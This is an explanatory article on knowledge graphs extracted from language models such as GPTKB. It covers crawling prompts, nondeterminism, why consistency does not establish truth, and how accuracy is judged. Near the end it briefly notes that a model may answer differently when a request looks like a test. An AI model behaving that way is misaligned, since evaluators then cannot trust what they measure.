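# Factual accuracy of knowledge graphs extracted from language models, and why consistency does not establish truth

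## What is a knowledge graph extracted from a language model?

A knowledge graph is a collection of short factual statements about named things, in a form a computer can search. Each statement is a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as (Vienna, country, Austria). Triples that share a name are linked, so a reader or program can go from Vienna to Austria and then to Austria's neighbours. Many authors call this a "knowledge base". Volunteers have written some of the best-known graphs by hand, and software has compiled others from encyclopedias and web pages. A newer kind is extracted from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

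A language model computes a likely continuation of whatever text it receives, using billions of numerical parameters set by training on a very large body of text. It contains no list of facts, but it can answer "Austria" when asked which country Vienna is in, without looking it up in a document. To extract a knowledge graph, a program prompts the model for all the facts it can give about one thing, stores the answer as triples, and repeats this for each new thing the answer mentions. The resulting graph can reach 100 million triples, some true and some false.

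Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built GPTKB, the first graph of that size, and describe it in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. Its entry for Vienna has 58 triples, including (Vienna, currency, Euro), (Vienna, area, 414.87 km²) and (Vienna, famousFor, Sigmund Freud). Freud is an entity, a named thing that can be the subject of further triples. The area is a literal, a value such as a number, a date or a descriptive phrase, and has no triples of its own. Literals make up about 64 million of the 101 million objects in GPTKB. The Vienna entry also contains (Vienna, capital, Austria), which is true if the predicate means "is the capital of" and false if it means "has as its capital". The graph doesn't specify which meaning applies, because Hu and colleagues imposed no standard vocabulary.

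In older knowledge graphs, a doubtful triple can be traced to an editor, a fact box or a sentence. Volunteers edit Wikidata, which holds about 1.6 billion statements. YAGO takes its statements from Wikidata and from the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles. Other projects, such as NELL and ReVerb, use software to extract statements from ordinary prose, often without working out which names refer to the same thing. A triple extracted from a model's parameters has no such source to read, so anyone who wants to check it has to find evidence afterwards. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) lists this lack of references as the first limitation of its own graph.

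An extracted graph also differs from Wikidata in purpose. It is partly a record of what a model presents as fact, including errors, whereas an editor who finds a falsehood in Wikidata should delete it. Hu and colleagues keep the customary term "knowledge base" but consider "belief base" equally appropriate.

### From preset questions to crawling

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) popularized the idea of treating a language model as a store of facts. It introduced a test called LAMA, which turned recorded facts into sentences with a gap. For (Dante, born-in, Florence), the model received "Dante was born in" and a blank, and the test measured how high "Florence" ranked among some 21,000 candidate words. The facts came from several collections, including 41 Wikidata relations with up to 1,000 facts each and 305 questions from a reading-comprehension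 dataset. Petroni and colleagues wrote the sentence pattern for each relation by hand and could use only answers one token long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Google's BERT-large, the best of the models tested, captured about as many facts as conventional software extracted from texts known to state them.

Scoring a test like this is easy because every question comes with its answer. Hu and colleagues object that it suffers from an availability bias, a term Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1973 for judging by whatever comes to mind most readily. An experimenter can only ask about topics that somebody has thought of, so the test misses whatever else the model has stored. GPTKB lends this objection some support. It contains 342,000 triples with the predicate *historical_significance*, 84,000 with *art_style* and 24,000 with *hobbies*. Wikidata has no such properties, so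 test questions drawn from it would not have covered them. The objection concerns coverage, however, and although open extraction addresses it, the results are harder to score because there is no answer key for 84,000 statements about art styles. Open extraction also doesn't entirely remove the experimenter's influence, since the wording of the prompt still affects the output, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

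Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, extracted graphs without preset questions. Their procedure, LMCRAWL, starts from a single seed entity, such as Alan Turing. It prompts GPT-3 first for the relations that apply to Turing, such as *place of birth* or *educated at*, and then for the objects of each relation. Both prompts contain worked examples from Wikidata. In the second prompt, some examples have "Don't know" as the answer. Cohen and colleagues chose these from questions that GPT-3 had answered wrongly, to encourage it to abstain where it was likely to err. They also worded each relation in several ways and kept only the objects that at least two wordings produced, an early use of agreement between answers as a filter for truth. They tested the method on 140 seeds and went at most two steps from each, partly because of the cost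 and partly because a mistake at one entity can lead to more mistakes at the entities reached from it.

### How the extraction works

Prompting a language model separately for every relation of every entity does not scale to millions of entities, so Hu and colleagues used one prompt per entity to build GPTKB. They started with Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who imagined a web of linked documents in his 1945 essay "As We May Think".

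In the prompt, they address the model as an expert in building knowledge bases and request all the facts it knows about the subject, as a list of triples. They tell it that the number of facts may be "between 50 to 100 or more" for very popular subjects and as low as 5 or 10 for less popular ones. The model should return an empty list if it does not know the subject or if the subject is not a named entity. Every named entity needs at least one triple with the predicate *instanceOf*, which gives the kind of thing it is. The model should avoid wordiness and put each object in a separate triple. A feature of OpenAI's interface forces the output into the required format.

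Hu and colleagues added the suggested numbers because, without them, the models returned lists of similar length for everyone, when Einstein should get a longer list than an obscure chemist. The numbers clearly affected the results. About 860,000 entities have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50, and most of the others have close to one of those two values. The length of an entry is therefore weak evidence of how much the model has stored about the subject, and a suggested minimum may also lead a model to fill out a thin entry with guesses. The models often returned an empty list, and only 2.9 million of the 5.8 million entities prompted produced any triples.

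The next step is to identify new entities among the objects and queue them as subjects. The triples about Bush yield MIT, where he worked, and Everett, Massachusetts, where he was born. The queue must exclude literals, such as dates. Early crawls began collecting translations and facts about words, and existing name-recognition software did poorly on short labels without surrounding sentences. Hu and colleagues eventually gave the labels back to the language model in bulk and had it separate names of people, organisations or works from dates, web addresses and wordy phrases.

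The crawl is breadth-first, so it processes every entity one step from the seed before those two steps away, and so on in layers. MIT is in the first layer out from Bush, Alan Turing in the second and Kyoto in the third. Hu and colleagues stopped at the tenth layer because of their budget, with entities still in the queue.

What the crawl leaves behind is repetitive, because the model has no memory of the names it used in earlier answers. *instanceOf*, *isA* and *InstanceOf* all turned up as separate relations. To merge them, Hu and colleagues sorted the 788,000 relation names by frequency and compared each with all the more frequent ones, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. A name *r* joins its closest match if their similarity exceeds

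threshold(*r*) = 1.4 × log(frequency of *r*) / log(frequency of the commonest relation),

with a floor of 0.75 and a ceiling of 0.95. If the commonest relation has about three million triples, as *instanceOf* does in the finished graph, names with fewer than roughly 3,000 occurrences get the lenient floor and those with more than roughly 25,000 the strict ceiling. Rare variants thus disappear easily while common relations stay distinct. This left 567,000 relations. The same method cut the classes (the objects of *instanceOf*) from 103,000 to 4,715, which the language model then arranged in a hierarchy from general to specific.

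Duplicate entities are harder to deal with, and the first GPTKB removed only some of them. Hu and colleagues merged entries for people, such as John F. Kennedy and John Fitzgerald Kennedy, if they had the same date of birth, very similar names and 30 percent of their triples in common. They did not try to merge other kinds of entities, so the River Elbe, for example, remained in the graph under at least five names.

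### The GPTKB versions

Three large extractions have followed this general plan. The first (v1.1 in the table) used GPT-4o-mini. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with GPT-4.1, a stronger and more expensive model. GPTKB 2.0, from 2026, takes its facts from GPT-5.1 and uses the cheaper GPT-5-mini to sort names.

| Graph | Source of the facts | Triples | Entities | Cost of model calls | Running time |
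|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB v1.1 | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 (with trial runs) | 27 hours |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,136 | 18 days |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 | 70 days |

Even the most expensive of these graphs cost less than 0.02 cents per triple. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate by Heiko Paulheim of $2 to $6 per triple for graphs that people write by hand and 1 to 15 cents for older automatic methods. But the extracted graphs' cost per triple counts false triples as well as true ones.

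The drop in size from v1.5 to 2.0 is partly due to a change in what counts as an entity. The earlier graphs identify entities by name, so they split a thing with several names into several entities and merge different things that share a name. For example, the city of Munich and Steven Spielberg's 2005 film *Munich* share an entry. In 2.0, every entity has a unique identifier, a one-sentence description and a list of aliases. When a name appears as an object, the pipeline retrieves the five existing entities with the most similar names, and the model uses their descriptions and the current triple to determine whether the object is one of them. If it matches none, the model writes a description for it, and a second check compares that description with those of existing entities with exactly the same name. The pipeline now also uses the triple to distinguish entities from literals. *GPTKB 2.0*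 (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) gives the example of "01099", which is a literal when it is the postal code of a Dresden district and an entity when it is the name of a band.

The prompt for facts also changed. It now includes the description, so that a request about *Munich* the film does not return the population of Bavaria's capital, and it suggests 25 to 50 facts or more for very popular subjects, half the earlier figure. Identifying entities by name alone would have given the same graph 2.3 million entities instead of 1.6 million, and would have confused about 132,000 of them with namesakes. Only about a million of the 47.7 million calls to the models were requests for facts.

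Each of the three large graphs comes from a single run, with one seed and in one language, so none has a repeat run to compare it with. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a tool that makes repetition easier. Released in November 2026, it runs the 2.0 procedure from a web browser on any topic and with almost any model, and lets the user set the seed, the language, the number of facts per entity and a spending limit. Its graphs are smaller than the earlier three. The largest reported, on Germany with Berlin as its seed, has 223,237 triples and took 6.3 days.

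### Temperature, and why identical requests get different answers

A second run with the same model and the same prompt will not necessarily yield the same triples. One cause is deliberate. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain how a model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. With the usual temperature setting *T*, the probability of token *i* is

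*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then draws a token at random with these weights. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model gives "Graz" a probability of 0.6 and "Linz" 0.4 as the birthplace of a minor painter. About four runs in ten will then contain Linz. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens the odds to 0.69 against 0.31. At zero the software makes no draw and takes the likeliest token, so the answer is Graz every time. The temperature has no bearing on where the painter was in fact born.

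Giordano and Razniewski (2025), who repeated small extractions on single topics, report in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* that the first GPTKB ran at temperature zero. This should make a run exactly repeatable, but in practice it often does not. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its last digits. For example, in standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A provider processes many customers' requests in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the tiny difference can swap the top two tokens when their scores are almost equal.

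In a September 2025 essay for *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He explained why this looks random from the outside. The main reason, according to the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, is that the load on the provider's servers varies from moment to moment, which changes the batch size, and customers can't control that. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs.

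Such differences can multiply in a crawl. The model computes each token from the text before it, so one changed token can change the rest of a list of triples. A changed object also adds a different entity to the queue, which leads the crawl to different neighbours. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect of rounding across several models and types of chip, and found that it hardly changes token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but considerably changes those between 0.2 and 0.8. A birthplace to which the model gives a probability of 0.99 will therefore appear in nearly every run, whether or not it is correct, while the painter's birthplace may be Graz in one run and Linz in the next.

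## How does a consistent statement differ from a true one?

Hu and colleagues found that three of the five entries for the River Elbe in the first GPTKB give its length as 1,094 km and two give it as 1,091 km. Someone might call the triple (River Elbe, length, 1,094 km) consistent in any of four senses, and it can be consistent in one sense but not in another.

The triple is reproducible if a second run with the same model, prompt and settings also returns 1,094 km. It is robust if the figure stays the same when the settings change, for example if the prompt is in German, the crawl starts from Hamburg instead of Vannevar Bush, or the temperature rises from 0 to 1. It is internally consistent if nothing else in the same graph contradicts it. GPTKB fails this test because the two entries with 1,091 km contradict the triple. The fourth sense is agreement between models, which means that a second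 model, such as Meta's Llama, also returns 1,094 km. Giordano and Razniewski treat a change of model as one more test of robustness, but it deserves a separate name because a second model has different parameters, whereas the other tests all draw on the same ones.

Either of these properties can occur without the other. If a model returned both lengths of the Elbe in every run, its graphs would be reproducible but would contain the same contradiction each time. If it gave the painter's birthplace as Graz in one run and Linz in the next, each graph could be free of contradictions even though the two disagree.

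All four tests compare outputs with other outputs. Whether a triple is true depends on the world, in this case on the length of the Elbe. No matter how many runs return 1,094 km, someone still has to measure the river, or look up a measurement, to find out whether the figure is right.

### Why the same answer can be false

The argument that consistency does not entail truth has three premises:

1. A procedure can return the same output whatever the facts are.
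2. If it does, the output is the same when the statement is true as when it is false.
3. One thing entails another only if the first cannot hold while the second fails.

A model can return the same statement in every run even if the statement is false. Suppose a model's training text ends in 2021 and the model returns (United Kingdom, monarch, Elizabeth II) in every run. This triple was true on the morning of 8 September 2022 but false by that evening, after the Queen's death. The model would return the same triple before and after her death because nothing in the model had changed.

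The same example covers the other kinds of consistency. The model would also answer Elizabeth II in German and from any seed. A second model with training text from the same period would give the same answer. The rest of the graph would also match this answer, with Charles as heir to the throne and Elizabeth's reign still open-ended.

When a language model repeats a statement, the repetition might make the statement more probable, but it does not entail that the statement is true. Unlike a machine that prints a fixed answer, a language model gets its parameters from text by people who mostly had some contact with the facts. If Vienna were in Hungary, the text and the model's answer would probably be different. How much probability repetition adds depends on how errors arise.

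A triple can be stable, true, both or neither. The examples below assume that there were ten runs and that the painter was born in Graz.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | (Vienna, country, Austria), in all ten runs | (Transamerica Pyramid, hasArchitecturalFeature, two wings near the base), in all ten runs |
| Unstable | (painter, birthPlace, Graz), in six runs | (painter, birthPlace, Linz), in four runs |

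The run counts are invented, but Giordano and colleagues did find the triple about the Transamerica Pyramid, a San Francisco skyscraper, in a graph extracted from the model GPT-6-Luna. The triple is false because the building's wings are near the top. If the triple did recur in every run, it would be a fixed error, which is a falsehood that recurs about as often as a true statement. The painter's birth in Linz is a scattered error, which changes from run to run. Comparing runs can expose a scattered error, but it cannot distinguish a fixed error from a true statement, such as a fact about Vienna.

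In *KScope*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) also classified models' answers by consistency and correctness. They sampled each model's answer to a question about 100 times, using 20 different wordings, and applied statistical tests to find which answers were clearly more common than the rest. If one answer leads, the model's status on that question is "consistent correct" or "consistent wrong". If several answers tie for the lead, the status is "conflicting correct" when the right answer is among them and "conflicting wrong" when it is not. The fifth status, "absent", applies when the model spreads its answers evenly over all the options or mostly gives invalid ones.

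Xiao and colleagues tested nine models on four sets of questions, two medical and two general, and found a single leading answer, right or wrong, more often than a tie. When answers did tie, the correct one was usually among them, but the questions had only three options, so any two chosen at random would include the correct one two-thirds of the time. "Consistent" also has a weaker meaning here than in the table above. An answer with a probability of 0.6, against 0.2 for each of the others, can count as consistent even though four samples in ten differ from it. Still, the classification includes a category for confident, repeated mistakes, which a measure of stability alone would count as successes.

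### What a contradiction proves

Inconsistency is more informative than consistency. GPTKB has five entries for the Elbe, two giving its length as 1,091 km and three as 1,094 km. If "length" means the same measurement in all five, at most one figure is correct, so two, three or all five of these triples are false. A reader can work this out without knowing anything about the river. If all five entries had given 1,094 km, they could all have been correct or all have been wrong.

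True statements never contradict one another, so deleting every false triple from a graph would remove all its contradictions. The smallest number of deletions needed to remove the contradictions is therefore a lower limit on the number of false triples, but there is no corresponding upper limit.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, use a formula that contains both quantities. They asked models to compare pairs of things, such as which of two events came first or which of two cities lies further east. Let *A* be the set of the model's answers, *M* the set of all ordered pairs, and *C* a set of trusted statements. The inconsistency score is

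*I*(*A*; *C*) = min |*A* \ *B*| / |*M*|,

where *B* ranges over all the contradiction-free sets of statements that include *C*, and |*A* \ *B*| is the number of answers that are not in *B*. If *C* is empty, *B* can be any contradiction-free set, and the score is the share of answers that would have to go for the rest to fit together. If *C* settles the whole truth, *B* can only be the truth, and the score becomes the ordinary error rate. The first minimum covers every set that the second does and many more, so it can't be larger.

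A model's inconsistency score can be much lower than its error rate. If a model put 20 events in exactly the reverse of their real order, all its answers would be wrong, but its inconsistency score would be zero because none of them would contradict each other.

All 12 models that Lin and colleagues tested gave contradictory answers on at least one task, but GPT-4o gave none when comparing the positions of 20 American cities. Answers based on a mirror image of the United States, with California on the Atlantic, would have been just as consistent. Lin and colleagues also reconstructed a map of the states from GPT-4o's answers, and had to compare it with a real map to find that it was similar, with some local errors.

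Only a contradiction proves an error, and much apparent inconsistency in an extracted graph is only missing information. Suppose a graph contains (Marie Curie, spouse, Pierre Curie), but Pierre's entry lists no spouse. Marriage is symmetric, so the graph is incomplete, but the triple is true and nothing in the graph contradicts the missing one. One-sided statements like this are very common in GPTKB. The graph would contain a proven error only if Pierre's entry described him as a lifelong bachelor.

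A single mark for "true" or "not true" does not distinguish a gap in what a language model can supply from a contradiction. Allen and Chhikara have the model assess each statement twice, and record separately whether it could verify the statement and whether it could refute it. A statement with neither mark is a gap, and a statement with both is a contradiction.

The difference between gaps and contradictions also matters when comparing runs. If one run gives the painter's birthplace as Graz and the other gives it as Linz, at least one is wrong, but if the second run omits the birthplace, there is no conflict. Two runs could have no triples in common and still contain only true ones, for instance if one listed Vannevar Bush's employers and the other his inventions. Low overlap between runs is therefore poor evidence of falsehood, unless one knows how much of the difference comes from conflicting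 answers.

Finding contradictions also requires rules that the triples don't contain. (Vannevar Bush, birthPlace, Everett) and (Vannevar Bush, birthPlace, Massachusetts) are both true because Everett is in Massachusetts, but a person can't be born in both Graz and Linz. To distinguish these cases, a program needs rules specifying that a person has only one birthplace and which places lie inside others. GPTKB has no standard vocabulary, so it lacks such rules for most of its relations. A search may therefore find few contradictions in it because there were few rules to apply.

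### Reliability, validity and coherence

Measurement theorists, especially in psychology, have long distinguished an instrument's reliability from its validity. An instrument is reliable if it gives nearly the same reading each time it measures the same thing, and valid if it measures what its user wants to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilograms too much is highly reliable, so stepping on it again will not reveal the error.

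In the simplest model, each reading *x* is the sum of three parts,

*x* = *t* + *b* + *e*,

where *t* is the real weight, *b* is a constant bias and *e* is random error that averages out to zero. Over *n* independent readings, the random part of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The bias stays at three kilograms however often one weighs oneself, and the readings alone do not reveal it. To find *b*, one needs an object of known weight. Triples aren't numbers to average, but fixed errors correspond to *b* and scattered errors to *e*, and the object of known weight corresponds to evidence from outside the model.

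Textbooks often add that an instrument cannot be valid unless it is reliable. This holds for an extraction procedure as a whole, since a model that gives two birthplaces for one person is wrong some of the time. But a single triple can be true even if the model does not produce it consistently. The painter was born in Graz, for example, although four runs in ten give a different city.

Giordano and Razniewski (2026) found high reliability with varying validity in *Beyond Questions*. They ran 20 models five times each on requests for everything the model knew about a subject, and the overall scores hardly changed between runs. But the share of triples that the reference texts supported differed widely between models, at 64 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 93 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Running Gemini again would confirm the 64 percent without raising it. The stable scores are also averages, which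 can stay the same while the underlying triples change.

The argument so far depends on truth being a relation to the world, which some philosophers have denied. According to coherence theories of truth, which Harold Joachim and Brand Blanshard defended in the twentieth century, a statement is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. Coherence usually requires the beliefs to be consistent and also to support and explain one another. If such a theory is right, a sufficiently coherent graph might seem to be true by definition.

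The standard reply is that many incompatible sets of statements are each coherent, and they can't all be true. Bertrand Russell illustrated this in 1907 with Bishop Stubbs, a historian who died of natural causes. One can build a coherent story in which the bishop was hanged for murder, complete with a victim, a trial and newspaper reports. Lin and colleagues give a modern example, a "world" in which every country is at the North Pole and covers one square metre. In their own tests, twenty events can be put in 20! different orders, about 2.4 billion billion, and each is free of contradictions. If no two events happened at the same time, exactly one order is correct.

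Defenders of coherence theories reply that the relevant system is the set of beliefs people actually hold, including those they form by observation, or the set they would hold at the end of an ideal inquiry. Whether this rescues the theory is still disputed, but it doesn't justify checking an extracted graph only against itself. The graph would have to fit a much larger system of beliefs, and comparing it with that system requires outside evidence.

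Research on the internal workings of models faces a similar problem. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses probes, small programs that read a model's internal numbers to detect whether it represents a sentence as true. Coherence is convenient for training a probe because it needs no answer key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a probe should not detect belief in both "even" and "odd". However, properties other than truth also pass this test, such as being what most Westerners believe. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore consider coherence too weak on its own to identify a belief.

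### A record of beliefs or a source of facts

How much a false triple matters depends on what the graph is for. If the graph is meant to record what the model holds to be true, the false triple about the Transamerica Pyramid is a finding about the model. Razniewski, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Twins*, argue for building large, readable copies of models' "factual knowledge (or beliefs)" for analysis and auditing. Giordano and colleagues describe their extraction tool as a way to inspect beliefs, both true and false, and direct anyone who wants correct triples to external evidence. If the graph is instead used as a source of facts, for example in a guide to San Francisco, the same triple is a mistake, even if a thousand runs return it.

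*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) treats accuracy and consistency as separate research questions about GPTKB v1.5, a knowledge graph extracted from GPT-4.1. Some of its results do not depend on accuracy. For example, the graph describes 196,000 subjects as female and 168,000 as male, a ratio of 1.16 to 1, whereas Wikidata has about five men for every woman. This would be an interesting fact about GPT-4.1 even if many of the individual triples were false. The finding does depend on reproducibility, because v1.5 comes from a single run and another run might produce twice as many men as women.

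When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly, it answered that it would know of more men than women, and they marked this answer as false. But only about 22 percent of the people in the graph have a stated gender, so even a reproducible ratio of women to men may reflect when the model mentions gender rather than how many women and men it has stored.

A record of what a model encodes should take stability into account, because a triple that appears once in a hundred runs is weak evidence of anything the model encodes. But the record should not contain only stable triples. Suppose a painter was born in Graz, and the model gives Graz as the birthplace in six of ten runs and Linz in the other four. The most faithful entry is "Graz 60 percent, Linz 40 percent". Keeping only Graz would hide the fact that the model's answers vary, and requiring the same answer in nine of ten runs would leave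 the painter with no birthplace. Someone who wants facts needs only Graz, but needs evidence about the painter to know that Graz is correct.

The two uses partly explain why researchers disagree about what to call these graphs. Most philosophers hold that nobody can know a falsehood, so "knowledge base" seems to imply that the contents are true, while "belief base" does not. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and surveys 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists. One definition requires a true belief that is also consistent with the model's other beliefs, so neither truth nor consistency is enough alone. Another, called g-knowledge, treats knowledge as a basic state that cannot be broken down into truth, belief and justification. As the paper applies g-knowledge to models, there is no real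 difference between knowing and believing.

Hu and colleagues place GPTKB in this last category because it contains false and inconsistent statements. The classification is candid, but it keeps very little of the ordinary meaning of "knowledge", and readers who see only the graph's name will probably expect more.

The term "belief base" also has problems. Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like state in a model to be coherent, uniform across subjects, used in producing the output, and accurate on questions the model would be expected to get right. They doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs and prefer to look inside the model, but an extracted graph is built only from behaviour. More recent evidence is more favourable to the term. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred beliefs from models' outputs and tested how well these beliefs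 predicted what the models did. They found that the most capable models are usefully described as having beliefs, and that the predictions generally improve with capability.

Giordano and Razniewski regard the question as unsettled and use "knowledge" only to mean what a model produces when prompted. In this sense, a model can "know" that the Transamerica Pyramid has wings near its base. They acknowledge that a model may encode information that its answers do not show, and that it may answer differently when the request looks like a test.

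## How do evaluators decide whether an extracted statement is true?

The accuracy of a knowledge graph is the share of its triples that are true. Marchesin and Silvello (2025), in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, write it as

*μ* = (1/*M*) Σ 1(*t*),

where *M* is the number of triples and 1(*t*) equals 1 if triple *t* is correct and 0 if it is not. The formula leaves open how anyone finds out which triples are correct. People can check them by hand, or a program can look them up in an existing graph such as Wikidata. A program can also search for text about each triple and have a second language model, the judge, decide whether the text supports it. The main published figures for large extracted graphs come from judges, so their meaning depends on what evidence the judge receives and how often it errs.

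### Checking by hand

To check a triple, a person must work out which entity it is about and then find evidence for the statement. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, allow about 45 seconds to identify an entity and 25 seconds to check each fact about it, using a cost model from Gao, Li and colleagues' *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* (2019). At that pace, checking all 101 million triples of the first GPTKB would take one person more than 700,000 hours, or about 400 years of full-time work, so evaluators check a random sample.

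Extracted graphs probably take longer to check than this, because evidence about a minor painter may be in a library and not online, and some triples make no clear statement. In a manual check of 100 triples from GPTKB v1.5, Hu and colleagues found 75 true and 14 false. They could not decide the other 11, mostly because parts of them were incomprehensible. The formula for *μ* does not cover undecided triples, so an evaluator has to choose whether to count them as errors or leave them out.

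Human evaluators also make mistakes. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) cites TRUE, a 2022 comparison of automatic fact-checking methods. The TRUE researchers rechecked 80 examples on which the three best methods all disagreed with the human label, and found that the label was wrong in 35. Automatic judges are usually tested against human labels, so some of their apparent errors may be human errors.

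### Looking the triple up in Wikidata

A program can easily count a triple as true if Wikidata contains the same statement, but the statement's absence is very little evidence either way, because Wikidata has many gaps. The open-world assumption, under which a missing statement may be true or false, therefore fits Wikidata. The closed-world assumption, under which a missing statement is false, fits complete records such as an airline's passenger list, where anyone not listed has no seat on the flight.

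Hu and colleagues found that more than 10 of the 41 triples about Vannevar Bush in the first GPTKB were missing from Wikidata. One of these correctly gives his affiliation with the US government, and another is off by one on the number of his children. An evaluator who treated every missing triple as false would mark more than a quarter of the entry as false, including the correct affiliation.

Wikidata also lacks many of the entities themselves. Hu and colleagues looked up 2,000 subjects from the graph in Wikidata and found 24 percent under exactly the same name and another 6.5 percent under a similar one. Some of the rest are invented, but many are real. In the tenth layer of the crawl, web searches confirmed that about 70 percent of the entities exist, while Wikidata had only a little over 20 percent. Checking triples against Wikidata alone would therefore leave out most of what is new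 in the graph or count it as false.

Evaluators can use Wikidata to refute a triple if the relation allows only one value. For example, if the triple and Wikidata give different birth years for a person, Wikidata's is usually more likely to be correct. But this method needs the same kind of rules as a search for contradictions within a graph, and GPTKB's predicates and wordy objects often have no exact counterpart in Wikidata.

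### Searching the web for evidence

Hu and colleagues evaluated the first GPTKB against the web. For each of 1,000 triples, a program sent the subject and the object to a search engine and kept the snippets from the top five results (the few lines of text shown for each result). It then gave the triple and the snippets to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, which labelled the triple "entailed", "plausible", "implausible" or "false".

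The sentence "Sigmund Freud practised in Vienna until 1938" entails (Sigmund Freud, workedIn, Vienna), meaning that the triple must be true if the sentence is. It makes (Vienna, famousFor, Sigmund Freud) more plausible but does not entail it. An entailed triple can still be false if the text is wrong, so checking triples against web text measures their agreement with that text.

Hu and colleagues stress that the judge only compares the triple with the snippets and does not rely on its own parameters. This restriction is justified because models can misjudge many triples when they rely on their parameters alone. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello tested four open models without retrieved text, in one case on 9,344 triples from DBpedia, a graph that takes its facts from Wikipedia. Human annotators had found 85 percent of these triples correct, but DeepSeek-V3 put the figure at 47 percent because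 it rejected almost half of the true ones. A judge that relies on its own parameters may also share errors with the model it is judging.

The search phrase in the GPTKB check contains the object but not the predicate, so the search is probably better at finding support than counter-evidence. Suppose an extracted triple gives Linz as the birthplace of a painter born in Graz. A search for the painter's name and "Linz" will favour pages that mention both, perhaps because of an exhibition there, and may miss the page that gives Graz as the birthplace. The judge would then have no grounds to call the triple false.

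### A fixed body of evidence

Search results change from day to day, so nobody can repeat the GPTKB check on the same evidence. Giordano and Razniewski avoid this in BeQu, the benchmark they present in *Beyond Questions*, by collecting the evidence once and publishing it. They drew 10,000 entities at random from Wikipedia article titles, keeping only those with an article of at least 2,000 characters and at least 10 statements in Wikidata. A language model also screened out ambiguous or uninformative names.

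For each entity, the evaluators stored the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages found through the Brave search engine, collected in March 2026. The average entity had 15 web pages with about 19,000 words in total. A program split this text into passages of at most 500 characters, which produced about 464 passages per entity.

To measure precision, the program finds the ten passages closest in meaning to an extracted triple and gives them to the judge, Google's open model Gemma 4 26B. The judge labels the triple "entailed", "contradicted" or "neutral", and precision is the share of triples labeled "entailed". To measure recall, the program uses about 110 reference triples per entity, which another model has already extracted from the Wikipedia article and the search snippets. The judge decides whether each reference triple follows from everything the tested model wrote about the entity.

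| | GPTKB v1.1 check | BeQu check |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | any in the graph | entities with a Wikipedia article |
| Evidence per triple | five snippets from a live search | ten passages from a fixed corpus |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 26B |
| Labels | entailed, plausible, implausible, false | entailed, neutral, contradicted |
| Sample | 1,000 triples | 1,000 triples per model and direction, from 500 entities |

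BeQu checks every model against the same evidence, so it is well suited to comparing models. Its absolute figures are less certain because a fixed corpus omits some information. In a test on 100 entities, Giordano and Razniewski collected up to 200 web pages for each and estimated that the first 20 contained 41 percent of the information in the full set. A true triple supported only by the 150th page will lower measured precision.

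The corpus will also become outdated. Giordano and Razniewski classified another 100 entities by how likely the facts about them were to change, and put 25 in the "likely" group, mainly young, living public figures. A future model could state a new, correct fact about one of them that contradicts the stored pages.

BeQu also covers easier cases than a full extraction does. Every BeQu entity has a Wikipedia article of some length, while most of the entities in the first GPTKB have no entry even in Wikidata. We can therefore infer little from a BeQu precision score about the long tail, where evidence is hardest to find.

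### What "plausible" and "neutral" mean

In the first GPTKB, the judge labelled 31 percent of the triples entailed, 61 percent plausible, 1 percent implausible and 7 percent false. "Plausible" means that the judge's five snippets neither establish the triple nor count clearly against it, not that the triple is probably true. The triple can be false but nobody has written about the matter, it can be true but the relevant sentence is outside the snippets, or it can be too vague for any sentence to settle.

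If the judge made no mistakes and the snippets were accurate, between 31 and 92 percent of the triples would be true, depending on how many of the plausible ones are true. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues describe the same graph much more harshly in *Introducing GPTKB to the Semantic Web*, a later paper that demonstrates v1.5, where they write that "more than 60% of the triples were estimated to be hallucinations". For that estimate to hold, at least 52 of the 61 percentage points labelled plausible, or about 85 percent of the plausible triples, would have to be false, because the implausible and false triples make up only 8 percent of the total.

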